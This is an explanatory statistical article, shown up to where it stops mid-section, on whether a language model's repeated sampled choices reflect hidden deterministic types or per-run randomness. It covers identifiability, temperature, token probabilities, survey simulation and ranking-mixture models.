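# What repeated and single choices reveal about hidden types and randomness in language models

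## Background: sampled choices, types and identifiability

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it ordinarily produces its answers by random draws. If someone asks a model the same two-option question many times, in separate conversations, the answers may differ. Researchers who study what models prefer, how they play games or how well they imitate survey respondents therefore tend to report shares, such as a model choosing option A in half of its runs. That share could arise because each run follows a fixed preference that differs between runs, or because every run is like a coin toss. Statisticians have long faced the same ambiguity in data from mixed populations, and we can use two of their ideas, the mixture and identifiability, to state the problem exactly.

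### How a language model produces a choice

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-token vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this many times to produce a full answer.

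The context of a choice is all the text available to the model when it makes that choice, including any text it has generated. The prefix of a draw is all the text before that draw, including the prompt and anything the model has already sampled.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so low temperatures widen the gaps between scores and high ones shrink them. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1, while at temperature 10 all four tokens have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. At temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest score, so the same context should always give the same text, but the output of commercial services still varies somewhat. The software developer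 Willison (2025), quoting an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of this variation to changing server load, which alters how many requests the hardware processes together. Some current models do not let users adjust the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for that Anthropic model, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

When the choice comes down to two tokens, A and B, only the gap d between their scores matters. At temperature T,

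P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

A gap of zero gives each option a probability of one half at every temperature. A gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 0.55 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.1. Large gaps leave almost no randomness. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sample from distributions spelled out in the prompt. On some of them, they found a gap of more than 14 between the top two tokens. At temperature 1, a gap of 14 gives the second token less than one chance in a million. By their calculation, a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the service allows at most 2.

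However, the randomness in a choice often enters before the final token, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and each token of that reasoning is itself a random draw. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's action and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the harder versions, Claude Haiku 5.5, playing the second role, chose Left about one time in five and Right otherwise. Foster read twenty of its replies, ten for each action. In the ten that ended in Left, the model broke a tie by looking at the two players' joint earnings. In the ten that ended in Right, it cited the larger weight that game theory gives to Right. Stated reasons do not prove what produced a choice, but this pattern suggests that the sampled reasoning can determine the choice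 before the model reaches the answer token.

A fresh context starts with only the prompt. Prompting does not change the trained weights, so two fresh contexts with the same prompt differ only through their random draws (and the small hardware effects above). In the main experiments, Foster began each decision in a new conversation. A single-shot sample is one choice from a fresh context, with no second choice that shares its sampled text. Most published shares are based on single-shot samples.

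### A model that answers A in half of its runs

Suppose a prompt offers two options, A and B, and a model answers A in exactly half of a very large number of fresh contexts. This could happen because half of the runs have a hidden type that always answers A and the other half have one that always answers B, or because every run picks A or B at random with equal probability.

A type is a latent (unobserved) component of the process that produces the choices, with its own probability for each answer. A deterministic type always gives the same answer to a given question. A persona is a type described as a character, such as a cautious accountant or a gambler. The first explanation has two deterministic types in equal shares, and the second has a single type that chooses A with probability one half. A type need not correspond to anything inside the network, and whether a language model keeps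 the same type from one answer to the next is a separate empirical question.

Suppose there are r types, that type k accounts for a share wₖ of the runs, and that a run of type k answers A with probability pₖ. The overall probability of A is

P(A) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wᵣpᵣ,

or in words, the sum over types of the share of the type times the probability of A given the type. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, describe the same structure as a draw in two stages: chance first selects a component and then draws an observation from it. The two explanations in the running question are extreme cases, and many others lie between them or off to one side.

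| Shares of the types | Probability of A within each type | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 1/2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 + 1/6 + 0 = 1/2 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 1, 1/3 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |

Each row of the table, apart from its last column, gives a mixing distribution, which is the distribution of choice probabilities across types, including each type's share. If types vary continuously instead of forming a short list, the only change to the formula is that the sum becomes an average over a continuous mixing distribution. Within-type randomness is the variation in choices that remains once the type is fixed. The first row has none, in the second row all of the variation is within the type, and in the third row a run departs from its type's usual answer one time in ten.

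Foster's experiments contain real cases that resemble several of these rows, except that the "types" are visible because they are versions of the prompt. Foster varied which action the prompt listed first. In a symmetric version of the game, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the player who wants to match. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so each action's share was exactly one half even though the model did not randomize. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash falls in between. Told to choose a named letter with probability one half, it chose that letter in 35 percent of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 67 percent when the prompt listed it second, which averages to 51 percent. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answering the symmetric game without reasoning, chose the action Top in 51.7 percent of replies overall, but the share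 ran from 17.5 to 82.5 percent depending on the letters and their order. The example of a true coin toss comes from the runs in which Foster gave the models a random-number tool. In those runs, Gemma 4 drew a number every time, used it to determine its answer, and chose the named letter in 48.5 percent of 480 replies.

Sorting Foster's replies by prompt version is enough to separate these mixtures. Hidden types are difficult to separate because they have no such label.

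Personas written into the prompt are visible in the same way, and they can show roughly how much randomness remains within a type. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) treats each persona as a type with its own choice tendencies. It fits a separate set of preference scores over 500 tasks to each of fifteen prompted personas of one model, Gemma-3-27B, and another set to the same model without a persona. Jang and colleagues measured the randomness directly by giving GPT-4o 100 pairs of a persona and a survey question, each 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 percent of the pairs all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 percent one answer made up more than 90 percent of the total. Many of these personas were close to deterministic types, at least for that model and those questions. This does not show that a model without a persona in its prompt is a mixture of such types.

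### What identifiability means

Any attempt to choose between the explanations from data is subject to sampling error. Foster calculates that if the true probability is one half, the usual 95 percent margin is about nine percentage points on either side with 120 runs and about 4.5 with 480. Four times as many runs halve the margin, so with enough runs the share of A can be estimated as precisely as one likes.

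Identifiability concerns what an analyst could recover from the exact distribution of the observed data, as if the number of runs were infinite, so more runs of the same kind cannot fix a lack of it. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, call this starting point "hypothetical exact knowledge" and distinguish identifiability from statistical inference proper. They also point out that identifiability has to come first, because if two settings of the parameters imply the same distribution of data, no method of estimation can converge on the true one, however much data it gets.

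Whether types can be separated from chance depends on what the analyst observes. With one choice per fresh context on a two-option question, even exact knowledge of the data distribution gives only P(A), which cannot separate them. Vandermeulen and Scott study groups of draws that are known to share a component. For two choices from the same component, the data distribution consists of the probabilities of AA, AB, BA and BB, which provide more information than P(A) alone.

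Identifiability also depends on which models the analyst considers. If all types are assumed to be deterministic, P(A) = 1/2 implies that half the runs are of the A type and half of the B type. If there is assumed to be only one type, the same probability implies that this type chooses A or B at random with equal probability. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, and the data can't show which assumption is right. A claim that a quantity is identifiable is therefore incomplete without the set of models it applies to.

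A set of models is strictly identifiable if any two different settings of the parameters give different distributions of the observed data. No mixture with two or more types can meet this definition literally, because the numbering of the types is arbitrary. Suppose type 1 has a share of 0.7 and answers A with probability 0.9, and type 2 has a share of 0.3 and answers A with probability 0.2. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 changes the list of parameters but not the predictions. With r types there are r! possible numberings (two for two types, six for three). Statisticians call this label swapping. Allman and colleagues disregard it and count a mixture as strictly identifiable if its parameters are unique up to the order of the types. This loses nothing of interest, because the mixing distribution doesn't depend on the order.

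Generic identifiability is a weaker requirement. It allows failures, provided that the parameter values at which they happen form a set of measure zero, as a line does within a square or a flat slice within a cube. A small example shows how this can arise. Suppose a model without a persona prompt behaves as a mixture of two personas, and experimenters can also prompt each persona separately and learn its probability of A exactly. Write a and b for these two probabilities and w for the share of the first persona in the mixture. Then P(A) = wa + (1 − w)b, and so

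w = (P(A) − b) / (a − b).

With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and P(A) = 0.5, the share is 0.5. The formula fails only where a = b, because any mix of two personas that behave alike on the question fits the data. These points form a flat slice with no volume in the cube of all possible values of w, a and b, so the share is generically but not strictly identifiable.

Under the weaker notion, parameters near the slice are identifiable in principle but very hard to estimate. An error of one percentage point in P(A) shifts the estimate of w by 1.25 points when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, but by 25 points when a = 0.52 and b = 0.48.

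The other caution is that the fair coin, one of the two candidates in the running question, is an exceptional point in a model with two types. It sits exactly at a = b = 1/2, where the share w has no meaning. Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis, because real data are unlikely to come from an exceptional point. Their argument is reasonable when there is no particular reason to expect such a point, but here there is. The ambiguity in w doesn't affect the mixing distribution, which has all runs at one half whatever the value of w. But if an analyst fits two types to such data, the estimated shares will be noise.

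### Why the answer matters

The two explanations make the same prediction for a single choice but very different predictions for a conversation. Suppose a run's type persists and each choice depends only on that type. If the question is repeated ten times, a run with a deterministic type gives ten identical answers, while a run that tosses a fair coin each time does so with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. In repeated matching pennies, an opponent who had seen one move could beat the deterministic run in every later round, but could never expect to win more than half the rounds against the coin-tossing run. People show a similar gap. Foster notes that in laboratory games, group frequencies often come close to the theoretical mix while individual subjects depart from it.

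Persistence of type is a strong assumption for a language model. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as holding a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to a single role at the start. If that is roughly right, a mixture of types could describe the later turns of many conversations well but the first turns poorly.

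The phrase "the model's preference" also means different things in the two cases. If each run picks A or B with equal probability, the model is indifferent between them, and the share of one half describes every run. If the runs divide into deterministic types, the same share describes only the population, and no individual run is indifferent. This matters in practice for survey researchers who use models in place of human respondents. Jang and colleagues describe the usual method as treating each call to the model as a fresh draw from the opinions of people who fit the persona. If a persona returns the same answer in all 50 calls, those calls provide about as much information as one.

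## Why one choice per context cannot separate types from chance

Many different mixtures give P(A) = 1/2, and more runs cannot distinguish between them if each run is a separate context with one choice, the runs draw their types independently from the same mixing distribution, and the analyst sees the choices but not the types. An experiment that sends the same prompt to a model in many fresh conversations normally meets all three conditions.

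### The likelihood of N single choices

Let p be the probability that a run of a given type answers A, G the mixing distribution of p, and μ its mean. A run of unknown type answers A with probability μ and B with probability 1 − μ. Since the runs are independent, their probabilities multiply. If a of the N runs answer A, the likelihood (the probability of the observed answers, treated as a function of the unknown G) is

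L(G) = μᵃ (1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵃ.

G enters this formula only through its mean, so two mixtures with a mean of 0.5 give the same probability to every possible sequence of answers, however large N is. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) notes that non-identifiable mixtures of this kind have equal likelihoods for any sample that could occur, so no data set can separate them. A Bayesian analyst who starts with even odds between two such mixtures will still have even odds after seeing the data.

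The result depends on each premise. If each context gave two choices from the same type, the probability of AA would be the mean of p², which can differ between mixtures with the same mean p. If all N runs shared one type, drawn once, the analyst would multiply probabilities across runs before averaging over types, and deterministic types would produce either N answers of A or none. If the types were visible, the analyst could sort the runs by type, as Foster did with versions of the prompt.

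The general statistical problem involves many coins with different biases, each tossed t times. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, point out that t tosses per coin give no information beyond the first t moments of the biases, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, where p is a coin's probability of heads. One toss per coin therefore gives information only about the mean. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, note that many distributions can maximize the likelihood. With one toss per coin, every distribution whose mean equals the observed share of heads does so. Software that fits hidden types to single choices will still return one of these distributions, but its starting values or built-in assumptions determine which one.

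*Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) shows that, with two types in equal shares, raising one type's probability and lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the distribution of a single choice unchanged. If both types start at 0.5, a shift of 0.25 gives types at 0.75 and 0.25, and a shift of 0.5 gives types at 1 and 0. Single choices therefore have the same distribution whether both types choose at random with equal odds or each type always makes its own fixed choice.

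*Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes that known moments still give bounds on the mixing distribution, and the mean is one such moment. Suppose a model answers A in 99 percent of runs and B in the rest. Types that choose B at least half the time can then make up at most 2 percent of runs, because a larger share would push B above 1 percent. We still can't tell whether 1 percent of runs come from a type that always answers B or every run has a 0.01 probability of answering B, but nearly all runs must lean strongly toward A. If the model answers A half the time, the bounds are almost useless, because they allow everything from a single type that chooses A and B with equal probability to two types that each always give the same answer.

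### Questions with more than two options

With k options, each type has a list of k probabilities that sum to one. Let mⱼ be the average probability of option j across types and nⱼ the number of runs that choose it. The same steps as before give

L(G) = m₁ⁿ¹ × m₂ⁿ² × … × mₖⁿᵏ.

Adding options to the question doesn't help. With k options, the data determine k − 1 free numbers instead of one, but all of them are averages. Suppose three options have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A single type that draws with those probabilities fits, and so do three deterministic types in those proportions. So does an even mix of two types, one that always chooses the first option and one that chooses the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4. For any set of shares, one purely random type and a set of deterministic types fit equally well.

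### A thousand runs and about 500 A's

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 single-shot samples and about 500 of them are A. Three mechanisms could produce this result: equal shares of types that always choose A and types that always choose B, a 50% chance of A in every run, or equal shares of types that choose A with probability 0.25 and 0.75. If we code A as 1 and B as 0, and let p be a type's probability of choosing A, the variance of a single choice is the variance of p between types plus the average of p(1 − p) within types.

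| Mechanism | Variance between types | Variance within types | Variance of one choice | Expected A's in 1,000 runs | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types at 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 500 | 15.8 |
| Fair coin in every run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 500 | 15.8 |
| Types at 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 500 | 15.8 |

The two components of the variance differ between the rows but always add up to 0.25, and we can estimate only their sum from single choices. The count of A's also has the same distribution under every mechanism. It is exactly 500 about 2.5 percent of the time and between 469 and 531 about 95 percent of the time. The order of the answers doesn't help either, because the runs are independent.

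When each run draws its type at random, the count varies exactly as much with deterministic types as with coins, because the number of runs of each type also varies. Deterministic types would give a steadier count if someone assigned exactly 500 runs to each type. The count would then be 500 every time, while with types at 0.25 and 0.75 its standard deviation would be 13.7.

### The same ambiguity in labor economics

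Economists met this problem in data on married women's work. A cross-section survey, which records each person once, might find that half of the women sampled have a job. *Labor-force participation rates and the supply of labor* (Ben-Porath, 1973), a comment on Jacob Mincer's model of women's labor supply, presented two extreme explanations. One is that all women are alike and each has the same chance of working in any period. The other is that some women always work and the rest never do. According to *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981), Ben-Porath noted that the cross-section data were consistent with both.

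Most women will build up some work experience over the years if the first explanation is right, but half will have none if the second is right. Heckman, who restates these extremes as draws from urns of colored balls, points to panel data, which follow the same people over time, as the way to tell such models apart. A survey team can return to the same woman a year later, but a second fresh context doesn't return to a language model's first run, because it lacks the text sampled in that run.

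### Collecting more runs

More runs only narrow the margin of error around the mean. A million runs, with a margin of about 0.1 percentage points, may be enough to show that the true share is 50.3 percent rather than 50 percent. But either share is consistent with a full range of mixtures, from purely random to purely deterministic.

The earth mover's distance measures the remaining error as the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Turning a single type at 0.5 into equal shares at 0 and 1 moves all of the probability by 0.5, so the two distributions are 0.5 apart. Because both produce the same single-choice data, any estimate must be at least 0.25 away from one of them. Tian and colleagues prove more generally that with t choices per chooser, the worst-case expected error stays above 1/(4t), however many choosers there are. At t = 1 this bound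 is 0.25, and the largest possible distance is 1.

### Reading the token probabilities

A researcher can sometimes read the probabilities a language model computes for each answer instead of sampling answers. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, develop this into a formal method. They define the pivot token as the first generated token that settles which option the model has chosen. In a reply that begins "I would choose Pampers", for example, the pivot is the first token of the brand name. They take the probabilities of the options at that position, rescale them to sum to one, and call the result the "model belief".

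Their test asked GPT-4o to choose between two diaper brands, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while the price of Pampers went from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. Sun and Zhang ran each of the 16 resulting scenarios 1,000 times at temperature 1. Averaged across prices, the sample variance for Pampers was 0.1109 when they recorded choices and 0.0046 when they recorded probabilities, so recording choices took about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision. To estimate price sensitivity to within 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, they needed 383 runs per scenario with choices and 16 with probabilities.

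This is much more efficient, but it estimates the same quantity. Sun and Zhang prove that the average model belief equals the long-run share of choices if tokens are sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. The model belief is the chance of choosing a brand given the text before the pivot, so averaging it over all the texts that could come before the pivot gives the overall chance. If the answer is the first token, every fresh context has the same prefix, and a single reading gives P(A), apart from small hardware effects. Infinitely many single choices would give the same number, and every mixture with that mean fits it equally well.

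In the diaper study, Sun and Zhang suggest that the model belief could be interpreted as a brand's perceived market share. At 34 cents, where about half of the choices went to Pampers, they suggest that most consumers may be near indifference. But the even split doesn't establish this, because a brand can also have half the market when every customer is loyal to one brand or the other.

If the network computes a probability of one half and the program then draws at random, the program produces that token by a coin toss. But a claim about types also concerns what goes along with the answer, such as whether a run that has answered A would keep answering A, and the probability of the first answer doesn't settle that. Probabilities read after different sampled openings carry extra information, because they show how far the earlier text had already determined the choice, but averaging them discards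 that information. These probabilities can also be hard to get. Sun and Zhang warn that providers may hide the intermediate text of reasoning models, and that the pivot is difficult to locate when a model weighs several options before answering.

### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature does not separate types from chance either. A 50/50 split between two answer tokens stays at 50/50 at every temperature above zero. An unequal split changes, but in the same way whatever mixture produced it. Suppose the token probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At temperature 0.1, the probability of A is about 0.9998, so the model appears to have a fixed preference for A. But the original split could have come from one type that moderately favored A or from a mixture in which 30 percent of runs firmly favored B. In the second case, lowering the temperature removes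 almost all of the minority's choices from the data.

When the model writes reasoning before it answers, the temperature also affects which reasoning it samples. Take a model that begins with one of two arguments. It uses the first with probability 0.6 and then answers A with probability 0.7. It uses the second with probability 0.4 and then answers A with probability 0.2. At temperature 1,

P(A) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

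If each argument and each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The probability of the first argument becomes 0.69, and the probability of A becomes 0.84 after the first argument and 0.06 after the second, so P(A) is about 0.60. At temperature 0, the model always uses the first argument and always answers A. The choices were evenly split and are now unanimous, and the experiment no longer measures the process that produced the split.

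Sun and Zhang observed related effects when they varied the temperature with Pampers at 31 cents. The model chose Pampers, the dominant brand, more often at temperatures below 1 than at 1, and the shares became more even above 1. They also caution that even the average model belief may differ from its value at temperature 1 when another temperature is used, because temperature affects the sampled text from the first token onward.

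### A survey simulation with one completion per question

Studies that use language models in place of survey respondents often generate only one completion per prompt. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, on 31 questions from the World Values Survey. It prompted them with up to eight attributes of a respondent from the survey's United States sample, such as age, religion and income, and compared the answers with those from a prompt without a persona. It generated one completion for each of more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, at a temperature of 0.3.

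Their main conclusion is that personas brought no consistent overall improvement. Qwen3-4B matched the respondent's actual answer in 39.8 percent of cases with a persona and 39.1 percent without one, and Llama-2-13B in 36.6 and 37.0 percent. Random guessing would give 27.3 percent. The lack of repeated completions doesn't undermine this comparison, because the expected match rate is an average of probabilities, which one draw per pair estimates without bias. The same holds for their second measure, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. However, the results describe the models at temperature 0.3, where a token split of 60/40 at temperature 1 becomes about 79/21.

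The paper's design can't show whether an individual simulated respondent would give the same answer if asked again. A match rate of 39.8 percent could mean that Qwen3-4B would get the same 39.8 percent of pairs right every time, or that it has a 39.8 percent chance of getting each pair right. "Reliability" in the paper's title means agreement with the survey, though the word also commonly refers to this kind of consistency. Taday Morocho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate the variation between runs and leave repeated runs to future work.

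This also affects how we should read the paper's results for small subgroups. Among the four farm owners in the sample, adding the persona raised Qwen3-4B's match rate from 33.6 to 39.5 percent. Four people with 31 questions each give at most 124 answers per condition. If the model's answers are fixed, a rerun would reproduce this difference of about six points exactly. But if they are random, and every answer in a condition has the same chance of matching, sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of about six points. The paper warns that estimates for small groups are unstable, but one completion per pair can't show how much of that instability comes from the model's randomness.

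Studies that repeat the same persona can measure how much its output varies between runs, and their results differ. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built personas from respondents to the European Social Survey and generated answers from each one repeatedly. The variation between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that a profile leaves unexplained. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) took three samples per persona and measured features of the writing. Averaged across those features, differences between personas accounted for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B but only 17 percent in MiniMax-M2-Her. These figures describe writing style rather than survey answers, so they can't fill the gap in the World Values Survey study, but they differ so much between models that assuming a value would be unwise. Taday Morocho and colleagues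 have up to 31 answers from each persona, but to different questions, so using them in place of repeats requires an assumption about how answers to different questions are related.

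## What single choices over many questions can show

The impossibility result concerns a single question, but most experiments ask many. For example, a model might compare every pair of jokes from a list of fifty, with each comparison in a fresh context. If each type answers from one consistent ranking of the jokes, its answers to different questions constrain one another, so the shares on many questions might reveal types that the share on one question cannot. This inference depends on an assumption, such as the consistent ranking, that links a type's answers across questions. Without one, the observed shares always fit a single type that answers every question at random, with those shares as its probabilities.

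### One noisy chooser or many exact rankings

Economists call the set of available options a menu. Under the logit choice rule, every option has a positive strength, and the chooser picks it with probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all options on the menu. Softmax is the same rule, where an option's strength is e raised to its score. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. The chooser picks them from the full menu with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In pairs, it picks A over B with probability 3/5, A over C with probability 3/4 and B over C with probability 2/3.

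The same numbers can come from a population of exact choosers, who each have a fixed ranking and always take the highest-ranked option on the menu. The share with each ranking is the logit probability of choosing its first option from all three, multiplied by the logit probability of choosing its second option from the remaining two.

| Ranking, best first | Share of choosers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
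| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15 |

A ranks above B in three of these rankings, whose shares add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, the same as the noisy chooser's probability of choosing A over B. The probabilities also match for the other two pairs and the full menu, so one noisy chooser and a mix of six kinds of exact chooser produce the same choice probabilities on every menu.

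The same construction, known as the Plackett-Luce model, works for any finite set of options. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes why. If we add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's strength, the order of the resulting scores has exactly the probabilities in the table. A chooser that draws new noise for every question follows the logit rule, while one that draws noise once and keeps it has a fixed ranking. With one choice per context, we see the result of only one draw, so we can't tell whether the chooser would have kept the same noise.

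The general result goes back to Block and Marschak (1960), who studied random utility models, in which every option has a random score and the chooser takes the highest. They showed, as Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, recounts, that under specified conditions choices fit such a model exactly when they fit some probability distribution over rankings. Falmagne later found the test that choice data must pass. It uses sums now called Block-Marschak polynomials, which *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) writes as

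K(D, x) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| P(x from E),

where the sum runs over every menu E that contains the menu D, and |E∖D| is the number of options E adds. Falmagne proved that a distribution over rankings fits the data if and only if none of these sums is negative.

In the example, taking D as the menu of B and C gives P(B from B, C) − P(B from A, B, C) = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This difference is the share of choosers with the ranking A, B, C, who choose B from B and C but switch to A when it is added. If adding A had raised B's share, the difference would have been negative, and no mixture of rankings could have fitted the data. With three options and data from all four menus, we can recover the share of every ranking this way. But these shares are unique only among mixtures of exact rankings, and the single logit chooser still fits the data just as well.

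With four options, even the mixture of rankings is no longer unique. Fishburn showed this in 1998, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). This is partly because the 11 menus of two or more options supply only 17 free probabilities, while a distribution over the 24 possible rankings has 23 free shares.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, give a simple example. In one population, half the choosers rank the options A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Rankings of any two or three options occur at the same rates in both populations, and so do top choices from all four. The populations differ only in whether the choosers who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and one choice per context never records both preferences for the same run.

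The data still limit which distributions of preferences are possible. *Attention Overload* (2021) explains that an analyst can bound the share of any pattern of preferences by finding its smallest and largest values among all the distributions that fit the data. In this example, anywhere from none to half of the choosers may prefer both A to B and C to D. Restricting the allowed preferences can also leave only one distribution that fits. For choices between gambles, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) identified the distribution by assuming that every preference obeys expected utility theory.

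Many language model experiments use only pairs, which contain less information than the full set of menus. Fifty items give 1,225 pair probabilities and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible rankings. Even so, pairs can rule out every mixture of rankings at once. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, which leads to the triangle inequality

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce the pair probabilities if and only if those probabilities satisfy this inequality for every three options. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* presents the inequality as a test for language models. If one third of choosers rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The left side is then exactly 1, the maximum the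 inequality allows. If those three probabilities were each 70 percent, the left side would be 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could produce them.

Passing the test doesn't show that there are several choosers, because one chooser's ranking may change from one moment to the next. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same inequality to individual people.

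### Assuming a formula for the choices

Researchers can narrow the possibilities further by assuming a formula for each type's choice probabilities. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit rule for menus of two. If option i has the score uᵢ, then

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

Only differences between scores matter, so n options have n − 1 free scores and n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 50 options, the model must fit 1,225 probabilities with 49 numbers, so the data can easily contradict it.

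In a Bradley-Terry mixture, each type has its own scores, and the probability of choosing one option over another is the average across types, weighted by their shares. With two types and n options, there are 2(n − 1) free scores and one free share, for a total of 2n − 1 unknowns. Four options give seven unknowns but only six pair probabilities to determine them, while five options give nine unknowns and ten pair probabilities.

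Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable if we know the probability for every pair among at least five options. The proof turns the equations for the pair probabilities into a system of polynomials. For almost all parameter values, this system has at least two solutions, the true one and the same solution with the type labels swapped. If it has exactly two at one suitable test point, it has exactly two almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues checked such a point with computer algebra software, using strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the first type and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the second, with a share of 0.3 for the first. For more than five options, they add one option at a time, and its two strengths, one for each type, solve a pair of linear equations except in rare cases.

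So, as the objection suggested, a functional form can make it possible to identify two types and their shares from single choices in separate contexts, provided that there are no more than two types and both follow the formula. However, the exceptions include the case we started with. Suppose two equally common types have strengths of (3, 3, 1, 1, 1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1). Every pair then splits evenly. The types (3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1) and (1/3, 3, 1, 1, 1) give the same result, and so does a single type that tosses a fair coin for every pair. Zhang and colleagues consider such cases special enough to exclude by assumption, but we most want to understand the runs of a model that splits evenly on every pair.

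Nearly deterministic types cause a related problem, because we can use the formula to distinguish types only through probabilities that differ from 0 and 1. If we add a fifth option E at the bottom of every ranking in the two populations from Li and colleagues' example, and give each type Bradley-Terry scores spaced 10 apart, no pair probability differs between the populations by more than about 0.00002. For each pair that could separate the populations, we would expect only one answer in about 44,000 comparisons to help distinguish them.

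The theorem also leaves open what happens with three or more types. Li and colleagues trained a small language model to sort synthetic rankings into the groups that had produced them. With three or four groups, the model did no better than guessing when given only pairs, but it could identify the groups from longer rankings. Assigning each answer to a group is harder than estimating the groups' shares, so this doesn't prove that the shares can't be estimated from pairs.

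Results for complete rankings are stronger. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, showed that these mixtures are not strictly identifiable when there are too many types for the number of options. But according to Fang and colleagues, mixtures of up to 24 types are generically identifiable with ten options. However, a complete ranking is a form of repeated measures, because it contains several comparisons by the same chooser.

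### Looking for several orderings in one language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) made the most thorough attempt to find hidden types in single comparisons by language models, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on four tasks. In the two tasks with correct answers, the models chose which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which joke is funnier and, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared in both orders under four wordings of the prompt, with random letters as labels, and the models answered each version repeatedly.

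The first step was to test whether a single noisy ordering could explain the answers. If every item has one score, and each choice adds independent noise from the same distribution to both scores, the probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then

P(i over k) ≥ max{P(i over j), P(j over k)}.

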